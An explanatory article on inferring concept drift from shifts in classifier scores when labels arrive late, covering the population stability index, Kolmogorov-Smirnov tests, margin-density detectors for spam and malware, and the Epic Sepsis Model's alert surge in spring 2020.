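# Using shifts in a classifier's scores as a stand-in for concept drift when labels are late or missing

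## Classifier scores, concept drift and delayed labels

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and genuine card payments. Most classifiers in lending, medicine and security take a set of inputs for each case (for a payment, the amount, the country and the time of day) and return a score, usually the probability that the case belongs to the category of interest. The organisation that runs the model chooses a threshold, and its staff or software act on every case that scores above it, for example by blocking the payment, declining the loan or sending a nurse to the bedside. The label is the true outcome of the case, such as whether the payment was fraudulent or whether the patient died in hospital. Developers train the model on past cases with known labels, and the only direct way to measure how well it works afterwards is to compare its scores with new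 labels.

A model can become less accurate if conditions change after training and nobody updates it. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) gives the example of the grocery delivery firm Instacart, whose model for predicting whether a shop had an item in stock fell from 93% to 61% accuracy when shoppers began stockpiling during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift. Teams that get labels promptly can detect it from a rising error rate. Without prompt labels, many teams watch the model's scores, which are free and available immediately. They compare the distribution of scores in a reference window, often the period just after training, with the distribution in a later monitoring window, and treat a difference (a score shift) as a sign of concept drift.

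### Why labels come late or never

To label a payment as fraud, a bank has to wait for the cardholder to notice and dispute it, and then investigate. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Part of the wait for loans comes from how default is defined. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) define default as three missed payments in a twelve-month cycle, so a lender that approves 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% needs the whole year to learn whether about five of them default. The delay is shorter for a model that predicts death in hospital, which gets its label when the patient dies or goes home.

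Some labels never arrive. If a bank declines a loan because its model predicts default, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, as Cloudera Fast Forward Labs points out. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) treats such labels as infinitely delayed. Labels can also be expensive to collect. Cloudera quotes an estimate that checking 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily messages for hate speech would take $50,000 and 350 paid workers every day.

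Late labels hurt performance even when all of them eventually arrive. Gomes and colleagues generated an artificial stream of 100,000 cases with three abrupt drifts and ran a model that resets its components whenever its error rate jumps. With immediate labels, the detections clustered right after each drift. When labels came 10,000 cases late, the detections were late too, and the model went through longer stretches of accuracy below 50%, the average for guessing between two equally common classes.

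### Covariate shift, base-rate shift and real concept drift

Write X for the inputs of a case and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. In the broadest usage any change in P(X,Y) over time is concept drift, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adopts that definition. It is too broad to be of much use to someone deciding whether to replace a model, so most authors split the joint distribution into two factors:

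P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of incoming cases. P(Y|X), which a classifier is trained to estimate, is the chance of the outcome for a case with given inputs.

In covariate shift, which many papers call virtual drift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A lender that opens a branch near a university will see younger applicants, but an applicant with a given age, income and credit history is as likely to default as before. In real concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, interest rates rise, and applicants with the same details now default more often. du Pisanie and colleagues give the same two explanations when a credit model mispredicts the number of defaults. Either the risk attached to given attributes has changed, or the mix of attributes has.

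The joint distribution can also be written as P(Y) × P(X|Y), the frequency of each class times the distribution of inputs within that class. In a base-rate shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, as when a flu epidemic makes flu more common without altering its symptoms.

The three categories overlap, and the reason is Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) note in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* that a change in P(Y) can also change P(Y|X). Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of people without flu have one. When 5% of the population has flu, about 30% of the people who cough have it. When 20% has flu, about 67% of them do. A base-rate shift is therefore, strictly speaking, also real concept drift, at least wherever the inputs leave some doubt about the outcome. A simple base-rate correction can often repair the scores, because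 the odds of the outcome change by the same factor for every set of inputs (4.75 in the flu example).

A base-rate shift also changes the inputs. In the flu example, the share of people with a cough rises from 13.5% to 24%, which can be measured without testing anyone for flu. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) uses this kind of change to detect a base-rate shift in a stream of unlabeled cases. It can do so because it assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Without that assumption, a rise in coughing could be due to flu, hay fever or summer smoke.

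### How teams measure a score shift

The usual measure comes from credit scoring. The analyst cuts the range of scores into bins, computes the share of cases in each bin for the reference window (the old share) and for the monitoring window (the new share), and adds up over the bins:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

This is the population stability index, which is zero when the two windows have identical shares. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a gain in one bin cannot cancel a loss in another. Opposite changes can cancel in a plain average. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that when one attribute moves applicants towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average predicted risk can stay the same, and an analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly call the population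 stable.

The customary alarm level is 0.2, which Solozobov calls a common industry heuristic, though practice varies. Du Pisanie and colleagues repeat bands proposed by the credit-scoring author Lewis: below 0.1 is no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 is a small change, and above 0.25 is a substantial one. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) describes a team that uses 0.10 as its warning level.

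These numbers are conventions. Yurdakul and Naranjo object in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that banks use them without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of cases and the number of bins. With ten bins, a fixed reference and 1,000 cases in the monitoring window, chance pushes the index above about 0.017 one time in twenty. With 100 cases, that threshold rises to about 0.17, close to the usual alarm level of 0.2. A PSI of 0.2 can therefore be noise in a small clinic but far more than chance would produce at a national bank. The index also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one window and occupied in the other.

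The other common tool is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It finds the largest gap between the two windows in the share of cases scoring at or below any given value, then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if both windows came from the same distribution.

With many cases the answer is nearly always "almost never", however small the gap. du Pisanie and colleagues take a reference sample of 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size with 50.5% men. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, over a change that hardly any lender would care about. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs ran into the same trouble with scores. Its researchers took about 495,000 records of forest cover, scrambled some of the input columns at three points to create drift, and let a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores decide when to retrain. The test called for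 retraining at all 13 steps, while the model's accuracy had really moved out of its normal range at only three. (The windows held 35,000 records each, so tiny differences were enough.)

These statistics measure the size of a change but don't identify its cause. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's credit file for marketing. A model that counts recent credit enquiries then rates the whole population as riskier, though nobody's risk has changed.

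### Why the scores can miss real drift

A classifier computes its score f(X) from the inputs X alone, without the label, which is not yet known. The distribution of scores therefore depends only on the formula f, which stays fixed until someone retrains the model, and on the distribution of inputs, P(X). If neither changes, P(Y|X) can change by any amount without affecting the distribution of scores or any statistic a monitor computes from it, such as the mean score, the share of cases above the threshold, the population stability index or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

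Suppose a model scores only two kinds of case. Group A makes up 80% of cases and always scores 0.1, while group B makes up the other 20% and always scores 0.9. At first the scores are well calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies, so 10% of group A and 90% of group B have the outcome. The threshold is 0.5, so the model flags all of group B and none of group A. Out of 1,000 cases, it classifies 720 correctly in group A and 180 in group B, for an accuracy of 90%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, is also 90%.

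In scenario 1, group B grows from 20% to 40% of cases and nothing else happens. The mean score goes from 0.26 to 0.42. With one bin for each group, the population stability index is

(0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.058 + 0.139 ≈ 0.196

This is just under the 0.2 alarm level and well above the 0.1 warning level. If group B had reached 41%, the index would have been about 0.215 and the alarm would have gone off. Yet the model is as accurate as before. It correctly classifies 540 cases in group A and 360 in group B, which is again 900 out of 1,000. Retraining on the new data would produce the same two numbers the model already has. The staff who handle flagged cases now get 400 per 1,000 instead of 200, but a new model would not solve that problem.

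This is covariate shift. The outcome's overall frequency rose from 26% to 42%, but this is not a base-rate shift in the sense above, because the mix of inputs within each class also changed. Group B used to supply 69% of the cases with the outcome and now supplies 86%.

In scenario 2 the groups keep their original sizes, with group B at 20% of cases, but the true rate in group B falls from 90% to 50%. This could happen if group B was a pattern of payments that fraudsters favoured, and ordinary customers took it up while some of the fraudsters moved on. The classifier still gives group B a score of 0.9, so every score statistic is unchanged and the population stability index is zero. But accuracy has dropped to 82%, and false alarms have risen from 20 to 100 per 1,000 cases, which is half of all flagged cases.

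| | At the start | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's share of cases | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| True rate in group B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Mean score | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Population stability index | – | 0.196 | 0 |
| True frequency of the outcome | 26% | 42% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The only visible symptom of scenario 2 is the gap between the mean score of 0.26 and the true frequency of 18%, and seeing that gap requires labels.

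Real drift does not always lower performance either, although Cloudera Fast Forward Labs writes that it does. If the true rate in group B had risen to 95%, P(Y|X) would have changed and accuracy would have risen to 91%. Iovine and colleagues say that only degradation calls for action and that improvements should not set off alarms.

Specialists have long known about this blind spot. Zliobaite (2010) asked in *Change with Delayed Labeling* when a change can be detected before labels arrive, and Gomes and colleagues divide the answer into four cases. If P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, the drift is important and observable. If only P(X) changes, the drift is observable but does not change the correct decisions. If only P(Y|X) changes, the drift is "important & unobservable". If neither changes, there is no drift.

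Later work has reached the same conclusion, that a change in P(Y|X) can't be detected without labels if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of all cats becoming dogs overnight and all dogs becoming cats, with no change in the pictures, so that nobody could detect the switch from the pictures alone. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a method can detect drift without labels only when the distribution of the inputs changes, whether or not P(Y|X) changes too. Solozobov makes the argument for any statistic computed from X, and a test on loan data with artificially flipped labels supported it.

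Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, studied a model that ranks stocks and a second model that estimates from the inputs how wrong each ranking is likely to be. Sanderink proved that if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same, these error estimates, however they are pooled across stocks, cannot detect better than chance when the whole strategy has stopped working. This condition is strict because it requires the way the inputs vary together to stay the same, as well as the distribution of each input.

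Sanderink then tried the method on photographs. When corruptions such as blur changed the pictures, the pooled signal had an AUROC of 0.955 over 10,000 images. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When Sanderink changed the labels but not the pictures, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

### What monitoring tools tell their users

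Commercial and open-source monitoring tools offer score shift as a standard feature, mostly under the name "prediction drift", but their makers claim different things for it. Dataiku's *Prediction Drift* page is fairly careful, stating that a significant change in the predictions likely means that the underlying data has changed, which "could signal a concept drift". Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* guide lists prediction drift as one signal, with the population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test among its metrics, and rightly lists model performance as a separate signal that requires true outcomes. The documentation for an older Azure feature, which Microsoft scheduled for retirement in September 2025, went further. It presented drift in the inputs as "a proxy for the model's accuracy", on the ground that accuracy degrades when the data drifts from the training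 data, but Scenario 1 is a counterexample.

Other wording invites the same mistake. DataRobot's *Data drift* page uses "target drift" for a change in the model's predictions, although the target is what the model is trying to predict, and the predictions may no longer match it. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection* page recommends tracking the entropy of the predicted probabilities (how undecided the model is, on average) to catch changes in P(Y|X) when labels are late or missing. Entropy is calculated from the scores, so it would not change in scenario 2. The method can catch real drift only when the inputs shift too, and users who take the recommendation at face value will think it protects them against drift that it can't detect.

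How a team responds to an alarm matters as much as what the tool calls it. Evidently AI, which makes an open-source monitoring library, describes drift in inputs and predictions as "proxy metrics" for the period without labels. It suggests that users who detect drift can start labelling and retraining, or pause the model and make decisions some other way. Labelling a sample first would show that scenario 1 is harmless. A team that retrains automatically after an alarm is using it as a trigger, meaning that the alarm starts an action without further evidence. In scenario 1, that team would retrain unnecessarily. This advice doesn't help in scenario 2, where no alarm goes off.

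Scores may still be worth watching because scenario 2 may be rare in its pure form. Events that alter the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as a recession, a new disease or a change in the law, will often also alter who applies, who falls ill and what people buy. Some inputs also record earlier outcomes, such as the number of payments a borrower has recently missed, so real drift can eventually change P(X). Cloudera Fast Forward Labs makes roughly this argument. It accepts that nobody can confirm a change in P(Y|X) without labels, but treats inference from inputs as the best available substitute, which can be expected to miss some drift and raise some false alarms.

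In fraud detection, there is reason to expect real drift without any change in the inputs. Fraudsters want their payments to look ordinary, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes evasion attacks that change the pattern of fraud while preserving P(X). How often real drift also moves the inputs, and moves them far enough to show in the scores, depends on the population and the model, and can be measured only in cases where the labels eventually arrived.

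## Spam and malware detection: counting uncertain predictions as a drift alarm

Spam filtering is well suited to score monitoring. A filter classifies each message by inputs such as its words, links and sender, so a spammer has to change those inputs to get past it. Labels are also easy to get at short notice, because a person can read a message and say at once whether it is spam.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, describe Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3). It counts the cases on which a classifier is uncertain, raises an alarm when their share changes, and requests labels only then. They tested it on spam, phishing pages and network attacks. The evidence they cite for malware is thinner. Smutz and Stavrou found in 2016 that when malicious PDF files changed, the votes of an ensemble (a group of models that decide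 by voting) moved from near-unanimity towards an even split, but they only inspected the change by eye and did not build an alarm on it.

### Why drift should change the number of uncertain cases

A classifier gives scores near 0 or 1 to cases far from the boundary between its classes, and scores around 0.5 to cases close to it, where most errors happen. Training tends to place the boundary where cases are sparse, so a newly trained model has a predictable, usually small share of uncertain cases. If spam starts to look more like ordinary mail, some of it moves into the uncertain region and the share rises. Drift can also lower the share. In one artificial example, the two classes started close together and then moved, and the share of uncertain cases dropped by 72 percentage points while the error rate rose by 41. MD3 therefore treats a change in either direction as suspicious.

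The argument is strongest for models that spread their reliance over many inputs. Suppose half the trees in an ensemble classify a message by its words and the other half by its sender. If spammers change their wording but keep using the same servers, the word trees vote "genuine" while the sender trees still vote "spam", and the average score falls near 0.5. This disagreement reveals the change in wording without anyone labelling a message. A model that relies on only a few inputs lacks this check. When Sethi and Kantardzic ran MD3 with a form of logistic regression that discards most inputs, MD3 raised no alarm on the phishing data, and accuracy stayed at 86.9%, the same as for a model that was never updated.

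Changes far from the boundary matter much less. If genuine messages that used to score 0.05 now score 0.01, the population stability index may rise, but the filter still delivers them all. Likewise, in scenario 1 of the previous section, the group scoring 0.9 doubled in size but accuracy stayed the same. No case scored near 0.5 before or after, so a count of uncertain cases would correctly have stayed at zero.

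Sethi and Kantardzic checked this on artificial data with two shifts of equal size in opposite directions. A distance computed from the inputs alone was 0.58 for both. The shift away from the boundary left the error rate unchanged and changed the share of uncertain cases by only 4 points. The shift towards the boundary raised the error rate by 5 points and the share of uncertain cases by 42.

They also compared MD3's count with the average uncertainty over all cases, which earlier methods had tracked. They shifted the data's 15 useful inputs one after another for one class. Average uncertainty began to rise with the first shift. The share of uncertain cases did not move until the sixth, when it jumped by 50 percentage points, and the error rate jumped by the same amount with the seventh. In this example, the count did not react to shifts the classifier could handle and gave the alarm just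 before the errors rose.

### How the method works

The margin is the region in which the classifier counts as uncertain, and its definition depends on the type of classifier.

- A linear support vector machine computes a value w·x + b for each case and assigns the class by its sign. Training fixes a band on both sides of the boundary, and a case is in the margin if |w·x + b| ≤ 1.
- For a classifier that returns probabilities, a case is in the margin if the probabilities of the two classes differ by no more than a set width. With the usual width of 0.5, that means any score from 0.25 to 0.75.
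- Decision trees give no natural margin, so the method trains 20 of them, each on a random half of the inputs, and applies the same 0.5 rule to their averaged output.

Margin density (MD) is the share of cases that fall in the margin. To find its normal value, the method splits the labelled training data into five parts, trains on four, and measures MD and accuracy on the fifth, using each part once as the test set. The mean and standard deviation of each measure across the five runs become the reference.

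In use, the method updates a running average with every new case:

MD(now) = (N − 1)/N × MD(before) + 1/N × S

S is 1 if the new case is in the margin and 0 if it is not. N sets how quickly the average forgets old cases, and was 500 for three of the four security data sets. The method raises an alarm when

|MD(now) − MD(reference)| > θ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation from the reference and θ is a sensitivity setting between 0 and 3. Sethi and Kantardzic used 2. Say the normal margin density is 10%, σ is 2 points, and drift suddenly puts 30% of new cases in the margin. The alarm level is 14%, and with N at 500 the running average will reach it after about 110 cases.

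After an alarm, the method collects labels for the next N cases. It confirms the drift only if accuracy on them is more than θ standard deviations below its reference, and then retrains the classifier on those cases and computes a new reference. Otherwise it discards the labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

This arrangement assumes that somebody can supply labels on request. With fraud or loan defaults, drift could not be confirmed until the labels arrived. The margin is also set around 0.5, which assumes a decision threshold of 0.5. A bank that blocks payments scoring above 0.9 would have to move the margin to around 0.9.

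### Test results

Sethi and Kantardzic compared MD3 with two other detectors. One compares the histogram of each input between two windows and averages the differences, without using the classifier. The other uses every label to track accuracy directly, so it serves as the best case for comparison.

The controlled tests used six public data sets, including handwritten digits, wines, bank marketing and census records, each shuffled to remove any existing drift. From the midpoint on, values were swapped among the most informative quarter of the inputs, for one class only, so that the value of input 7 might appear under input 1. Accuracy fell sharply, for example from 83% to 56% on the bank data. In the control, swapping the least informative quarter instead never lowered accuracy by more than two points. A good detector should raise an alarm only when the informative inputs are swapped.

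The four security data sets are two collections of email, one of phishing pages and one of network traffic, with between 6,213 and 37,041 cases each. They contain natural drift of unknown kind and timing.

| Detector | Accuracy, six sets with induced drift | False alarms, induced drift and controls | Accuracy, four security sets | False alarms, security sets | Share of cases labelled, security sets |
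|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model never updated) | 76.7% | 0 | 72.8% | 0 | 0% |
| MD3, support vector machine | 91.8% | 1 | 90.3% | 2 | 11.2% |
| MD3, tree ensemble | 91.8% | 1 | 90.7% | 2 | 11.2% |
| Input histograms | 91.9% | 18 | 88.3% | 7 | 19.5% |
| All labels | 92.8% | 0 | 91.6% | 0 | 100% |

The accuracy and labelling figures are averages over the data sets, and the false alarms are totals. On the induced drift, MD3 and the input detector kept the classifier equally accurate. MD3's only advantage was that it raised one false alarm, compared with 18 for the input detector. Besides adding to the labelling bill, false alarms cause other problems in security work. Analysts stop trusting a monitor that is usually wrong, and an attacker can provoke alarms on purpose to use up the labelling budget.

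On the security data, MD3 was also more accurate on average, but the results varied by dataset. On one email collection, the input detector reacted late and its accuracy ended at 80.7%, against 87.3% and 89.2% for the two versions of MD3. On the phishing pages, the input detector did slightly better, with 92.8% against 91.7% and 90.8%. The detector that used all the labels found two drifts there, while MD3 found only one.

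MD3 did much worse in a later test by other researchers. Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, ran it on four artificial two-class streams with four abrupt drifts each. Over a range of permitted delays, its precision (the share of alarms that matched a true drift) never exceeded 0.05, and its recall (the share of drifts caught) never exceeded 0.16. On USENET1, a stream of newsgroup messages, it caught a quarter of the drifts, and only one alarm in seven was right. It still raised accuracy from 57% to 76%, but it used labels for 72% of the cases.

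Yu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they set θ to 3, the least sensitive value in the suggested range. That setting could explain some of the missed drifts but not the poor precision, since a higher θ should reduce false alarms. MD3's good results in 2017 may therefore depend a good deal on the data sets.

### What the induced drift did to the inputs

The controlled tests do not cover real concept drift of the kind that leaves the inputs alone. Call the class with swapped values class 1 and the other class 0. The overall distribution of inputs is

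P(X) = P(Y=0) × P(X|Y=0) + P(Y=1) × P(X|Y=1)

The swap changed only P(X|Y=1) on the right-hand side, so any change in it also changed P(X). Accuracy would not have fallen if P(X|Y=1) had stayed the same, so every induced drift that reduced accuracy also changed the distribution of the inputs. The tests show that MD3 can often distinguish harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. They can't show whether it detects drift confined to P(Y|X), and Sanderink's proof implies that it can't.

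The security data have the same limitation. Their inputs were also changing, since the input detector found confirmed drift in all four sets. One would expect such changes in spam and phishing, which is why the method suits them, but the results are not evidence about credit or medicine.

Yu and colleagues did include a stream in which P(Y|X) changed and P(X) stayed the same. Both of their own methods, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input, raised no alarms at all and so requested no labels. Three detectors with full access to labels scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on the same stream. (The stream had four classes, so MD3, which handles only two, could not run on it.)

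### Confident errors

Even when the inputs change, drift can move cases all the way across the uncertain region. Sethi and Kantardzic produced this in an artificial example by shifting all the inputs at once. The error rate rose by 50 points, but the share of uncertain cases changed by only 5 points for the support vector machine and not at all for the trees, because the classifier was now making wrong predictions with high confidence. The detector that monitored only the inputs recorded its second-largest change in that set of experiments.

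They consider such drift rare in practice and would leave it to separate methods that look for unfamiliar cases. This is plausible for a sensor that wears out, since one or two inputs usually go first, but less convincing for an opponent who is trying to be misclassified. A spammer who copies a real newsletter, sends it from a hijacked account and replaces one link changes most of the inputs at once, and most of the trees will vote "genuine". An earlier spam filter by Chinavle and colleagues (2009) used disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to retrain, and also checked labelled messages periodically in case a change had fooled most of the models into agreeing on the wrong answer.

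For the same reason, margin density would not detect the change in Scenario 2 of the previous section, where only the true rate of the high-scoring group changed. All cases scored 0.1 or 0.9 throughout, so margin density would stay at zero.

### Other detectors, and which of them need labels

MD3 came out of an older line of work on classifier outputs. Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany proposed in 2011 using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of outputs in two batches. (The population stability index is the sum of this divergence in both directions.) Their detector needs no labels to raise an alarm. On the four artificial streams in the tests by Yu and colleagues, it caught most drifts because it raised alarms nearly all the time. Its recall was at least 0.80, but its precision never exceeded 0.09, and 84% to 96% of the cases ended up needing labels.

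Ackerman, Raz and colleagues at IBM (2021) tried a similar idea on images and loan records in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*. They recorded the model's confidence in its chosen class and compared the distribution of these values with a baseline, again without production labels. To simulate drift, they left one class out of training and then mixed it into the test data in growing amounts. With a neural network trained on handwritten digits, the test detected the missing digit when it made up about 1% of cases on average. The figure was 4% for a simpler, less accurate model and about 8% for a network for small colour photographs.

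In these experiments, the models also often put the unfamiliar class into a familiar one with high confidence, and the test never detected cars when a model had trained without them. Repeated checking also caused false alarms. When Ackerman and colleagues used an ordinary t-test to compare each new sample of 20 images with the first, 58% of runs gave a false alarm before any drift had begun. Methods designed for continuous monitoring reduced this to 2% or less in two cases out of three.

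The American Express detector in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, published in June 2025, compares the inputs themselves and uses neither labels nor scores. It splits the training data, a reference window and the new window into batches, measures how far each reference batch and each new batch is from a training batch, and runs a paired t-test on the two sets of distances. Batching keeps the computation manageable for very large data sets.

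All of its tests used simulated data with 100 inputs. False alarm rates were between 3% and 6%, close to the intended 5%. The share of drifts it missed depended on the distance used. When the inputs began to vary together, one distance missed at most 5% of the changes, while a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input missed more than 90%. That distance missed more than 90% of the changes when the inputs' averages shifted slightly, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed none. The simulations did not include a classifier, so they do not show whether an alarm would have coincided with worse predictions.

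Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?* that error-tracking detectors have a different fault. They attribute every alarm to real drift, so they raise false alarms under covariate shift. Oda's monitor computes one statistic for each kind of change, and the one for P(Y|X) requires labels. The monitor made no mistakes in 40 artificial runs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

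The Prediction Uncertainty Index requires labels, although its name may suggest otherwise. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024; appeared at a 2025 conference) defines it as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, so it is an alternative to the error rate for use once labels arrive. Suppose a filter used to give spam a score of 0.9 and now gives it 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 it still classifies the spam correctly, but the index has risen from 0.1 to 0.4.

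Lu and colleagues prove that if the histogram of this index stays the same between two windows, the error rate does too, though the histogram can also change when the error rate doesn't. Their detector gave the best accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with established error-based detectors when the models kept learning throughout. It would also respond to scenario 2, where the share of the high-scoring group with an index of 0.9 rises from a tenth to a half, but only after the labels arrive.

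MD3 requests a few labels after an alarm, and so does Request-and-Reverify, a method that Yu and colleagues compared with it. The better of their two versions tracks the classifier's average uncertainty and raises an alarm when it rises by more than chance would explain. It then requests labels for equal numbers of cases from before and after the alarm, trains a new classifier on the earlier half and tests it on the later half. If the new classifier does clearly worse than when the cases are shuffled, the order of the cases matters and the method confirms the drift.

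On the same four artificial streams, it scored between 0.52 and 0.92 for both precision and recall, and used labels for 26% to 29% of cases. The labels reduce false alarms but can't recover a missed drift, because they are requested only when uncertainty rises. On the stream with unchanged inputs, uncertainty didn't rise, so no labels were requested.

CDSeer, a detector from Concordia University and the telecoms company Ericsson, avoids this problem by collecting labels on a regular schedule, whether or not there has been an alarm (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024, *Time to Retrain?*). It groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters, and an expert labels one case from each. CDSeer then spreads these labels to neighbouring cases and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. It raises an alarm when the predictions of the deployed model and the inspector start to differ more often.

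The method needed labels for only 0.6% to 0.8% of cases. On three data sets where P(Y|X) changed and the inputs did not, including Ericsson's own router data, it caught 80% to 100% of the drifts, and between 48% and 71% of its alarms were correct. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 96.6% to 96.8% on the router data, where failures are rare.

Pham and colleagues also ran ECHO, an older detector that requests labels for low-confidence predictions. On an artificial stream in which the correct answers reversed partway through, the model made few such predictions, so ECHO requested labels for just 0.03% of cases. Accuracy ended at 62%, compared with 74% for a model that was never updated.

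## Sepsis alerts in spring 2020: changed patients and a fixed threshold

Hospital staff can notice a score shift without running a detector, because the number of alerts changes. This happened in American hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic with the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

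In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. This was between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how much alert numbers rose at Michigan and three other health systems. It used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of patients who would have had an alert if daily alerts had stayed at 953, the number three weeks before the first case.

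| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 10% |
| +1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 11% |
| +2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 14% |
| +3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 14% |
| +5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 15% |

### What the missing patients can explain

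Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, since patients admitted for these are usually less ill than the rest.

Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the alert share only to 14.4%. If the missing patients would have triggered alerts at half the average rate, the share would have reached only about 12%. Their absence cannot explain the rest of the rise to 21%, because daily alerts increased by 410, or 43%, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

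The weekly figures also support this. One week after the first case, the share had risen to 11% but the number of alerts had fallen slightly, so the missing patients can explain the whole rise. Alerts started to increase in the second week and jumped in the third, which fits the arrival of COVID-19 patients.

Those patients may have been sicker. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died. If a given score still meant the same chance of sepsis, this was covariate shift, and the additional alerts were justified. Alternatively, the model may have given COVID-19 patients high scores because COVID-19, like sepsis, causes fever, fast breathing and low blood oxygen. A patient with a given score would then have been less likely to have sepsis than in 2019. That is real concept drift, and many of the additional alerts would have been false.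 Both could have happened, and which explanation fits depends partly on how sepsis is labelled, because severe COVID-19 can itself count as viral sepsis.

Doctors' behaviour may also have raised the scores. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so if doctors prescribed them to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, scores would have risen for that reason alone. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name this input as a possible reason for the model's poor results. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatments or tests.

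Alert counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. It may have fallen. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, though that compares different hospitals rather than one hospital over time. Doctors could have found out by reading the records of about a hundred patients with alerts from before and after the first case. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, so a hospital would have had labels much sooner than a bank waiting for loan defaults.

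Michigan could pause the alerts without knowing why they had increased. Nurses were getting more of them at a bad time, and Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. They also note that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so a correct alert for a COVID-19 patient might still have led to the wrong treatment. Retraining the model, however, would have made sense only if the relation between its inputs and sepsis had changed.

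### Why the position of the threshold matters

An alert count measures only how many scores are above the threshold. A small shift in scores can move many cases across the threshold if they were just below it, while a much larger shift elsewhere in the distribution can move none.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, 10 score 2, 30 score 5 and 60 score 20. Of the other 900, 700 score 2, 150 score 5 and 50 score 20. Then every score rises by 2 points, to 4, 7 or 22. One hospital uses a threshold of 6 and another uses 15.

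| | Threshold 6, before | Threshold 6, after | Threshold 15, before | Threshold 15, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 110 | 290 | 110 | 110 |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarms | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

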